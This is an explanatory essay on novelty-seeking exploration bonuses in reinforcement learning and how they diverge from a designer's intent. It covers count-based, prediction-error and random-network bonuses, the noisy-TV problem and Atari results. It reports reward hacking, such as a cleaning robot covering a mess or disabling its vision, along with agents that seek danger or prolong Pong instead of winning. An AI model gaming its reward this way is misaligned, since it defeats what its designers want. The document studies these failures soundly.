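# Novelty-Seeking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning and the Designer's Intent

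## Exploration, novelty bonuses and what the designer wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts what it does next, without being shown the right answer. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon, Go and Atari video games, to control robots, and to improve the reasoning of language models.

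A reinforcement learning agent learns only about what it has tried, so every training method needs some way of making it try new things. One common way is to add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching states or outcomes that are unfamiliar or hard to predict. The designer intends the bonus to help the agent learn the task, but an agent can collect it without doing the task.

### The learning loop

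Suppose a household robot has the job of tidying a flat. At each step, the robot is in a state, which consists of its position, its camera image, what its gripper holds and its remaining battery charge. It takes an action, such as driving forward or opening the gripper. The state then changes, and the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A policy can be a lookup table or a neural network, and it may choose actions partly at random. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, assuming that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future.

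The robot's objective is the sum of its rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards from now on, the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 0.39 of its face value; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 0.91. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onwards. A doorway pays the robot nothing, but it has a high value if a room full of scattered laundry lies behind it. Many learning methods estimate such values from experience, for each action in each state, and then pick the action with the highest estimate.

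### Why an agent must sometimes take actions that look worse

The greedy policy always picks the action with the highest estimated reward, so it can keep missing a better action whose estimate is too low. Suppose the robot finds early on that picking up socks in the hall earns a little reward. Its estimate for opening the bedroom door is low because it has never tried it, so it stays in the hall and the estimate never improves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Exploitation means using what the agent has already learned. An agent that only exploits can settle permanently on a poor policy, but one that only explores never uses what it learns to do the task.

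The simplest remedy is randomness. Under ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. This works when rewards are frequent but fails when they are rare. If the robot earns reward only when a cup reaches the dishwasher, and this takes ten correct choices in a row with four options each, random actions succeed about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly once in a million. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a beginner program that plays chess against a grandmaster-level opponent for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Random moves practically never win, so every game in the data has the same reward of −1 and the program has nothing to learn from.

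*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example that allows an exact comparison. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. It has two actions, and it must learn separately in each cell which one moves it right. To open a chest in the bottom right corner, it must move right N times in a row. Each move right carries a small penalty (0.01/N), and the chest is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1.

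An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per attempt, so it needs 2ᴺ attempts on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50. A purely greedy agent never goes to the chest, because it expects no reward there until the chest has been opened, and moving toward it is penalized. An agent that explores only where the very next step is informative also fails, because it stops moving right once it has learned what the buttons do in the first cell.

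An agent that assumes treasure until it has seen otherwise moves right whenever it has learned how, and it finds the best policy within N attempts, which here means fifty rather than a quadrillion. Osband and colleagues prefer an agent that draws a plausible set of value estimates at random before each attempt and acts on it, which takes about 2N attempts. So a bonus is not the only way to explore well. Optimism has a drawback in this example too, because the chest holds the bomb in half of all cases and the optimistic agent finds that out by setting it off.

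### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus builds the optimism into the reward itself. The basic formula is

training reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus.

The task reward is the numerical signal that the designer writes to stand for the task; the literature also calls it extrinsic reward, and calls the bonus intrinsic reward. The number β sets how much novelty is worth in units of the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same sum with a weight that the designer can shrink as training goes on. They add that the sum can also stand for a slightly different problem: maximise the task reward while collecting at least a set amount of novelty. (A constrained decision process has a similar form, but there the limit is a ceiling on expected harm.)

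The classic way to measure novelty is to count how many times the agent has taken an action in a given state. If the count is n, the bonus is 1/√n. The table compares this with a bonus of 1/n, which shrinks faster as n grows.

| Visits (n) | Bonus 1/√n | Bonus 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The square root in the standard bonus, β/√n, comes from statistics. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many visits. The bonus therefore tracks how far off the agent's estimates could still be. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed the family of algorithms from which this form comes, and with it there is a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The faster-fading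 1/n bonus has no such guarantee, because Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that any method whose bonus stays below a multiple of 1/n explores too little to have one. Practice does not always follow the theory, and Caron and colleagues give 1/n as the usual count-based bonus.

To see what β does, suppose that a trip to the kitchen earns the tidying robot a task reward of 0.2, and that it has made the trip 100 times but has never entered the storeroom. With β = 1, the total reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the kitchen and 1 for the first trip to the storeroom. If the robot finds nothing to tidy in the storeroom, the reward for going there stays above the kitchen's through the eleventh visit (0.302) and falls below it on the twelfth (0.289), so the robot has eleven chances to find anything that needs tidying. With β = 0.1, the kitchen's total is 0.21 and the storeroom's is 0.1, so a robot that compares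 only the next trip never enters the storeroom. Either setting can be wrong, because the larger one wastes eleven trips if the storeroom has nothing to tidy, and the smaller one leaves it untidy forever if it does.

Real agents look further than the next trip, and this is where the bonus gets its power. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes out the equation that the agent solves:

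Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + β/√N(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s, R is the average task reward so far, and N is the count. Because the next state's value includes its own bonuses, distant novelty raises the value of every step that leads to it. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 collected on the robot's fifth step from now adds about 0.66 to the value of the first step. The robot will therefore cross several familiar rooms to reach a new one, which it would rarely do by choosing actions at random.

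*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces exploration bonuses in decision processes back to Dyna-Q+, an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1990. The Dyna-Q+ bonus depends on how recently the agent visited a state, not how often. A count-based bonus fades because visit counts only go up, whereas the Dyna-Q+ bonus returns when the agent has not visited a state for a long time.

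Counting breaks down in large worlds. No two camera images of a flat are quite identical, so nearly every state that the robot meets has a count of zero, and everything is equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. Their method trains a model that assigns a probability to each observation, and compares the probability ρ before seeing an observation with the probability ρ′ after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count is

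ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing the pantry once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1 per cent to 1.98 per cent, the pseudo-count is 1. The model has learned a lot, so the pantry was nearly new to it. If the probability rises only to 1.01 per cent, the pseudo-count is close to 100.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the measure on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the true count. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, since by the end the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts did not match the true ratio. Osband and colleagues raise the more basic objection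 that such bonuses work well only when the model's measure of similarity between states suits the task. With a model of raw pixels, a new patch of sunlight on the carpet might count as more novel than a cup on the wrong shelf.

Counts and pseudo-counts remain in use. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) compares agents, one of which receives exactly β/√N on top of the game's own reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) places one of its methods for language models in the same count-based tradition. Another family of bonuses rewards the agent for the errors of a model that predicts what the agent will see next.

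### Intent, task reward and training reward

The designer's intent, the task reward and the training reward are different things. The designer's intent is what the designer wants the agent to do. For the tidying robot, that means an orderly flat with nothing broken, nobody's belongings in the bin and nobody tripping over the machine. The task reward captures only part of this. It might be one point for each object that the camera no longer detects on the floor. The training reward is the task reward plus the novelty bonus, and it is the only one of the three that the learning algorithm is designed to increase.

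Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot much like this one to describe how a task reward can fail to match the designer's intent. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. The second kind of failure is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

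*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, measures the gap between the reward and the designer's intent by scoring the agent twice. The agent learns from a reward function, while a separate performance function represents what the designer wants. In one environment, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and a box blocks its way. The performance function also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because those moves are irreversible. An agent can therefore earn a perfect reward and still perform poorly, and designers seldom have a separate performance function to detect this outside a test environment.

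The bonus also means that the training reward can differ from the task reward. If the robot pulls a row of books off a shelf for the first time, the designer is annoyed and the task reward is zero or worse, but the training reward may still go up because the event is new. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence of progress on the task, just as a rising task reward is weak evidence that the designer is getting what they want.

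A learner with limited time and limited senses sometimes gets closer to its designer's goal when its reward differs from that goal, so the best training reward is not always the one closest to the designer's intent. Animals, for example, cannot sense nutritional value directly, so they seek out certain tastes instead, and this has mostly served them well. Designers add a novelty bonus in the hope that seeking novelty will similarly help the learner reach the intended goal.

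### Four questions

Exploration can cause harm while the agent is learning. Amodei and colleagues note that a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This kind of harm can occur even when the task reward and the final policy are sound. The robot may learn the right lesson from trying the outlet, but damage itself and perhaps the flat in the process.

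Caron and colleagues point out that adding a novelty bonus changes the decision problem, and that a bonus that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the original task. They want bonuses that fade to zero once the agent has learned how its environment works. Whether a bonus fades depends on how it measures novelty and how much the agent has left to see.

Exploration can lead an agent to flaws in the task reward. Even if the novelty bonus has vanished and the final policy is optimal for the task reward, the designer can still be unhappy with the result. A robot that tries more things is more likely to find the dishwasher, but also more likely to find that covering the mess with a tablecloth earns the same reward.

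In the standard set-up, the agent stops exploring after deployment. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a trained agent that no longer learns at test time and only exploits the best option it has found. This leaves open whether agents continue to explore if they keep learning while people use them, or if their training has rewarded them for seeking information.

In each case, "conflict" can mean a logical incompatibility, where no agent could explore enough to learn the task and still do only what its designer wants. It can also mean a practical tradeoff, where an agent could do both, but only with slower learning, closer supervision or a weaker final policy.

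## What novelty bonuses make agents do

A count-based bonus depends only on how often the agent has visited a state. When the agent sees camera images or game screens, designers usually compute the bonus with a neural network instead. The network's output can be high for reasons unrelated to novelty, and the agent gets the bonus anyway. Agents trained this way have moved endlessly between two rooms, hopped around next to deadly obstacles, and kept a game of Pong going instead of winning it.

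### Prediction error

The simplest of these bonuses rewards surprise, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. A network called the forward model predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction. The forward model then trains on the new observation, so the same event produces a smaller bonus next time, and no bonus once the model predicts it accurately.

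Predicting every pixel works badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to it. Their remedy is a second network, the inverse model, which receives two successive images and has to work out which action the agent took in between. Leaves are no help with that, so the network learns to summarise an image by features that reflect the agent's own actions. The forward model then predicts only these features:

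bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η sets the scale. Pathak and colleagues tried this in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest about 270 steps away and nothing otherwise. Without the bonus, the agent never learned to find the vest. With the bonus it reached a perfect score, even when white noise filled 40 per cent of its view. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse once the noise was there.

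### Why some errors never shrink

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction error can be high:

- The model has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks information that it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
- Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Of these causes of prediction error, only a lack of similar examples has anything to do with novelty. Randomness causes the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment about an agent watching television static. A fair coin causes the same problem. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, a forward model that has learned all it can about the coin predicts 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 on every toss. A count-based bonus of 1/√n would fall to 0.01 after 10,000 tosses. With a prediction-error bonus, the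 tidying robot from the earlier examples could earn more by flipping a coin in the hall than by opening the last unexplored cupboard.

This can happen even when the world isn't random. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that a weak model or a partly hidden state leads to the same problem, because the agent cannot tell an event that nobody could predict from one that its own model cannot predict. They also built the thought experiment, using a nine-room maze that the agent had to cross to reach a goal. Without a television in the maze, the curiosity bonus made the task learnable, while an agent that received only the reward for the goal never found it in any trial. Adding a television and an action that changed its channel slowed learning drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

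### Random network distillation

Random network distillation changes the prediction task. It uses two networks, which both receive the observation the agent has just reached. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the images the agent has collected and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it falls to zero when the predictor matches the target on images of that kind.

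This procedure does not require predicting the future. The target always gives the same output for the same image, which deals with randomness, and the predictor can have the same architecture as the target, which deals with models that are too simple. Once the agent has seen both faces of the coin many times, neither face earns the agent much of a bonus, even though the next toss is still unpredictable.

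OpenAI, where the method's developers worked, overstated the case when it announced that these choices made the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem". A coin has only two faces, but a screen of static shows a different image every time, and the predictor has to learn the target's output for each one. Its error on static therefore falls only as fast as it can generalise from frames it has seen to frames it hasn't.

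The opposite failure occurs when the predictor generalises too well, which makes the bonus low in states the agent has not visited. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained a predictor on points that lie on a ring and found that the bonus in the unexplored middle was about as low as on the ring. The random target varied so smoothly that the predictor could match it in the middle too. An earlier test by Burda and colleagues with images of handwritten digits had suggested that ordinary training does not overgeneralise in this way. Other papers report related weaknesses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) finds that random network distillation barely detects small changes in the state and that its signal disappears over time. If the bonus fades too early, the agent stops exploring while there is still something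 to find. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) finds that bonuses are uneven at the start of training and match visit frequency poorly at the end.

Jeong and colleagues replace the random target network with a set of random waves whose scale the designer can choose. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari treasure hunt, their agent kept improving after the others had levelled off. But they say that the change does not by itself remove the noisy-TV problem, and their formula explains why. Suppose that an observation contains q irrelevant random numbers with standard deviation σ, and that the target has a length scale α. Two views of the same underlying state then have an average similarity of

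(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

on a scale where 1 means identical. With ten random numbers and σ = 1, a length scale of 1 gives a similarity of 0.004, so a state that the agent knows well looks new at every visit. A length scale of 10 gives 0.91, but it also blurs real differences between states. A single setting controls both effects, so a designer who wants sharp novelty and little sensitivity to noise has to know which parts of the image matter.

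### Paying for what the agent learns

An information-gain bonus rewards a change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first practical version for neural networks. Each weight in its forward model has a mean and a spread instead of a single value, so the network represents the agent's beliefs as a range of plausible rules for the world. The agent updates these beliefs after each step, and the bonus is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which measures how much they have changed. The thousandth toss of a coin yields almost no bonus because it barely changes the agent's beliefs.

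Their implementation divides each bonus by the median of recent ones, so the bonuses do not quite stop. They expect the differences in bonus between transitions to vanish once the model has learned everything, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one place to another.

Updating a belief after every single step is expensive. Caron and colleagues describe a cheaper version that trains several forward models and measures how much they disagree:

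expected information gain = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions).

Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Suppose that half of the models are certain of heads and the other half are certain of tails. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of zero. The bonus is the difference, one bit. One toss will prove half of the models wrong. Once all the models have learned that the coin is fair, both entropies are one bit and the bonus is zero. Caron and colleagues proved that an information-gain bonus tends to zero as data accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth and some technical conditions hold. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a random world. However, the theorem applies only in the limit of unlimited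 data, and an agent can do a lot of odd exploring before then.

Schmidhuber had also suggested rewarding learning progress, but for years researchers found it hard to measure without a lot of computation. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The bonus is the estimated old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. A coin the agent already understands gives the same error before and after training, so the agent gets no bonus for observing it.

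Hou and colleagues tested several bonuses on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
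| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The collapse in the first row contrasts with the white-noise test in the maze because the noise there was always on, whereas here the agent's own action triggers it. A burst of random numbers is therefore strong evidence of which action the agent took, which should lead the inverse model to keep the noise among its features. Random network distillation lost less, but its loss was still substantial. Learning progress held up best, but it covered less ground than two of its rivals when there was no noise, so a designer who chooses it gives up some exploration in worlds that don't need the protection. With only five runs and wide variation between them, the exact ranking is uncertain. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs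 as an open problem.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known results for novelty bonuses come from Montezuma's Revenge, a game now mostly of historical interest. The player collects keys and treasure in an underground temple, and the first level has 24 rooms. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and many obstacles are deadly.

Burda and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on this and five other Atari games that are hard to explore. The first received only the game's reward. The second also received the random-network bonus. The third received a dynamics-error bonus instead, for which the predictor predicted random features of the next screen from the current screen and the action, but was otherwise the same as the second. Most runs used 128 copies of the game in parallel and about two billion frames. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen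 one, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The table gives the mean scores at the end of training.

| Game | Random-network bonus | No bonus | Dynamics-error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
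| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the dynamics-error agent did far worse than an agent with no bonus because it ended up oscillating between two rooms. As a safeguard to make the test fairer, the researchers had made the game sometimes repeat an earlier action at random. At the edge of a room, one more step might therefore take the agent through the door, or a repeated action might leave it where it was. The two outcomes produce completely different screens, and no model can predict which will appear, so the doorway acted as a noisy TV.

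The agents without a bonus also failed to do what their designers wanted. They scored nothing on Venture and close to nothing on Private Eye because they rarely found a reward to learn from. The random-network bonus made a large difference in three of the six games and little or none in the others.

It also had a clear limit in its best game. The first level has six doors and four keys, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors locked, even though opening those would bring an immediate reward. Saving the keys did not earn enough novelty to outweigh those rewards, so the agent rarely stumbled on the right strategy. It needed to explore more, planning over long stretches of the game.

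### Why danger can be attractive

Burda and colleagues plotted the random-network bonus over the first episode in which the agent picked up a torch, which it reached after passing through 17 rooms. Many of the spikes coincided with events that a human player would notice, including four when the agent lost a life and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy. The bonus can therefore be high at moments that the designer would count as failures, though a single episode cannot show that the agent had learned to seek such moments.

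The agent's later behaviour is stronger evidence. Once it had collected all the rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

They suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. If the agent has stood on the safe floor 10,000 times and between the laser gates 100 times, a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, gives it 0.01 for the floor and 0.1 for the gates. Each fatal mistake also cuts short a visit to the gates, which keeps them novel for longer, and each game over sends the agent back to the start, where it gains more experience of the safest part of the game. Nobody tested this explanation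 separately, but it follows from how the bonus works.

How the designer adds up the bonus also affects which risks the agent takes. In most games the return stops at "game over", so an agent that dies expects no further reward. Burda and colleagues let the bonus continue into the next game. They give the example of Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she has to replay the dull opening, but she can still see the secret room on a later attempt. An agent whose return stopped at game over would lose all future reward by failing, so it might never try the manoeuvre.

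Letting novelty bonuses continue after game over can make an agent take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the agent survives a jump three times in ten. It can expect future bonuses worth 10 if it lands, 5 if it walks away, and 4 if it starts a new game. If the bonus stops at game over, the jump is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent walks away. If the bonus carries over, the jump is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so the agent jumps. Dying leaves the agent with 5 less than walking away in the first case, but only 1 less in the second.

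How much a novelty-seeking agent still loses by dying depends on how boring the start of the game is. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues describe death as just another transition for such an agent, which it should avoid only if that transition is boring. Their agents did avoid dying, because death returned them to an area they could already predict well. This deterrent is weak early in training, when the start of the game is still new.

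For the game's own reward, Burda and colleagues kept the usual rule that the return stops at game over. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent therefore learned two separate value estimates, one for the score and one for the bonus, and acted on their sum. OpenAI reported that a programming error once removed this protection, and that the team noticed only because the estimated value of the score rose and fell at regular intervals.

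Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the bonus carried over, and one run reached 21 of the 24. With the game's reward added, carrying the bonus over still led agents to more rooms but left their scores about the same. In a video game this is an easy way to get more exploration, since dying does no lasting harm. A robot that falls down the stairs may be damaged, and calculating its bonus as if it would restart intact gives it too little reason to keep away from the edge.

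### When novelty and the task coincide

Curiosity can also produce the behaviour a designer wants without any task reward. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with prediction error as its only reward, and it learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. It killed and dodged enemies without any specific reward for doing so, probably because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the level, which soon becomes familiar. It couldn't get past a pit 38 per cent of the way through, because clearing the pit takes 15 to 20 correct key presses in a row and the agent gets no bonus until it reaches the other side.

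This limit disappeared when Burda and colleagues used more computing power to run 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. Their agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, again without any reward from the game. In Mario, new scenery lies mostly in the direction of the goal, so an agent that seeks new scenery makes progress. In 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features used, an agent driven by curiosity alone scored more points than random play. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it did worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that games reward novelty-seeking so often because their designers lay out new sights to draw human players onwards.

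In Pong, seeking novelty and trying to win can lead to different behaviour. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, its rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down and began to cycle through random background colours. Winning had no meaning in that set-up, but OpenAI reports that the agent also tried to prolong the game when it played against the computer opponent. It had learned to return the ball, as the game requires, but used that skill to keep the game going rather than to win. In Bowling, the curious agent outscored agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI's explanation is that the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. The high score depended on this detail of the display, and the same bonus would presumably have taught the agent to throw gutter balls if the scoreboard had flashed after those instead.

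Useful behaviour can also fade as the bonus shrinks. Pathak and colleagues tested an agent trained on Mario's first level on the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training on the third level with curiosity as its only reward, the distance fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past a hard spot and had already learned to predict everything leading up to that spot, so almost no bonus remained to reinforce its skills.

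### Curiosity, control and lava

If dangerous places attract curious agents, one remedy is to add an opposing drive. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares novelty and information gain with empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the resulting state. If an agent has three actions that reliably lead to three different states, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment is zero when the agent's choice of action doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

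The grid world contains lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. The agent starts in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. It can reach a larger area beyond the gap by a short route over ice or by a longer, more reliable one. In the first experiment, each agent kept a table of what followed each action in each position and ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps.

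The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it repeatedly died by sliding into the lava because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip. The empowerment agent stayed at its starting position and never died. An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there. It discovered more states per death than the pure information-gain agent.

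The deaths on the ice are consistent with the proof that information gain fades to zero, because the proof doesn't limit how long the fading takes. In this experiment the agent learned a solid floor tile almost completely from one visit, but it needed many visits to estimate the odds of each slip, so it kept receiving a bonus for visiting the ice long after the bonus for the floor had stopped. Before it fades, the bonus can lead the agent into the lava many times.

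Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model of the world from images, and found a smaller advantage from combining the two drives. In grids with randomly moving walls, the information-gain agent fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal, partly because of how its bonus is calculated. The Dreamer version measures how much a new image changes the agent's estimate of the current state, whereas the bonus in the proof measures how much a new observation changes the agent's beliefs about the rules. A fair coin changes the estimate of the state by one bit on every toss, no matter how many tosses came before, so this version of information gain has the same weakness as prediction error.

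After this phase, the agents had to solve new grids for an ordinary task reward. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did best where the world was predictable, while those trained on empowerment did best where it was random. Agents trained on combined rewards generally did at least as well as those trained on either part alone. The grids were small, and Mantiuk and colleagues leave for later work how to adjust the balance between the drives to suit the environment.

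Empowerment also protects only the agent. It steers the agent away from lava because the agent's actions have no further effect there, but it has no term for damage to anything else. It would discourage the agent from breaking a vase in its path only if breaking the vase reduced the agent's own options.

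## Novelty bonuses that change the final policy, and ways to prevent it

An agent that stares at static or hops around deadly objects during training may still learn a good policy if the bonus that causes this behavior shrinks to zero. If the bonus persists, it can change which policy earns the most training reward. If it does, an agent that learns perfectly will do the task badly or not at all, and more training won't help.

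### When wandering beats arriving

Suppose the tidying robot works in an endless building. Reaching a goal somewhere in the building gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step onto a tile the robot has not visited, including the goal, gives a novelty bonus of b. The discount rate is 0.99. The robot can reach the goal in T steps over new tiles, or it can walk past the goal and keep going.

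Both plans earn the same bonuses for the first T steps, so those drop out of the comparison. The goal then adds 1 at step T, which discounting reduces to 0.99ᵀ⁻¹. The wandering robot misses that reward but collects b at every later step:

b × (0.99ᵀ + 0.99ᵀ⁺¹ + …) = b × 0.99ᵀ / (1 − 0.99).

Wandering is better if this sum is larger than 0.99ᵀ⁻¹. Dividing both sides by 0.99ᵀ⁻¹ gives

b × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) > 1, or b > (1 − 0.99) / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101.

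The distance T cancels out. With b = 0.02, the robot would give up bonuses worth 1.98 by ending the episode, so it walks past the goal however far away the goal is. With b = 0.01, those bonuses are worth 0.99, and the robot stops at the goal.

The same threshold applies to a single detour. Stepping onto one more new tile adds b immediately but reduces the value of the 1 + b at the goal by 1 per cent, so the detour increases the total discounted reward if b is more than 0.01 × (1 + b), or 0.0101. A higher discount rate lowers the threshold, so a smaller bonus is enough to cause a detour. At 0.999, which a designer might choose to give distant goals more weight, the threshold is about 0.001.

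Distance does matter once the robot knows the way. If it has walked the route to the goal so often that those tiles no longer give a bonus, a goal 100 steps away is worth only 0.37 to it now, and a bonus of 0.0037 on unexplored tiles elsewhere is enough to make it explore those instead.

*Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post, gives a general version of this argument and notes that the outcome is avoidable. Discounted bonuses add up to at most the largest single bonus divided by 1 − γ, so a designer could in principle set the goal reward above that. But the designer would have to know in advance how large the bonus will get, and neural-network bonuses have no natural scale.

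### Whether the bonus runs out

Now suppose the building has only 100 tiles and the bonus is β/√n, where n counts the visits to a tile. With β = 0.1, the bonus on a tile falls below 0.0101 on the 99th visit. After about 9,800 steps of even coverage, no tile's bonus is large enough to keep the robot from the goal. With β = 1, this takes about 980,000 steps. Because of the square root, a bonus ten times as large takes a hundred times as long to fall to the same level.

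*Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that shrink with the visit count, on the grounds that their sum is then finite. This is wrong for 1/√n, whose sum grows without limit. The bonuses for one tile total about 18.6 after a hundred visits and about 198.5 after ten thousand. In the small building, the agent ends up preferring the goal because the bonus per step falls and a discounting agent compares future rewards.

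In the endless building, the bonus per step never falls, because the robot can always step onto a new tile, which has a count of one and earns the full bonus. The same thing happens in any building too large for the robot to cover during training. A screen of static has the same effect in a single room if the bonus is a prediction error that never shrinks.

Even a bonus that fades can lead an agent away from what it most needs to find out. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At start-up the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark. Instead, it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. Inspecting is more informative because the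 agent can still simulate the display for itself, but if it plays instead, it can't tell a late alarm from one that will never ring.

But the lit display keeps producing varied observations, and a count-based bonus rewards variety. Viteri and colleagues proved that over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. Over an unlimited horizon, the bonus cannot distinguish between policies, because every policy collects an infinite total and an average of zero per step. These results describe the exact best policies for the bonus, so better training would not change them. Information gain works better because, if the agent considers only finitely many possible worlds and sums its gains without discounting, a strictly more informative policy always receives a larger total.

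### Easy games

Researchers have seen the drawbacks of novelty bonuses in ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning agent, training each version on 200 million frames per Atari game. Earlier papers had used different agents and training lengths, so nobody could tell how much of a high score came from the bonus.

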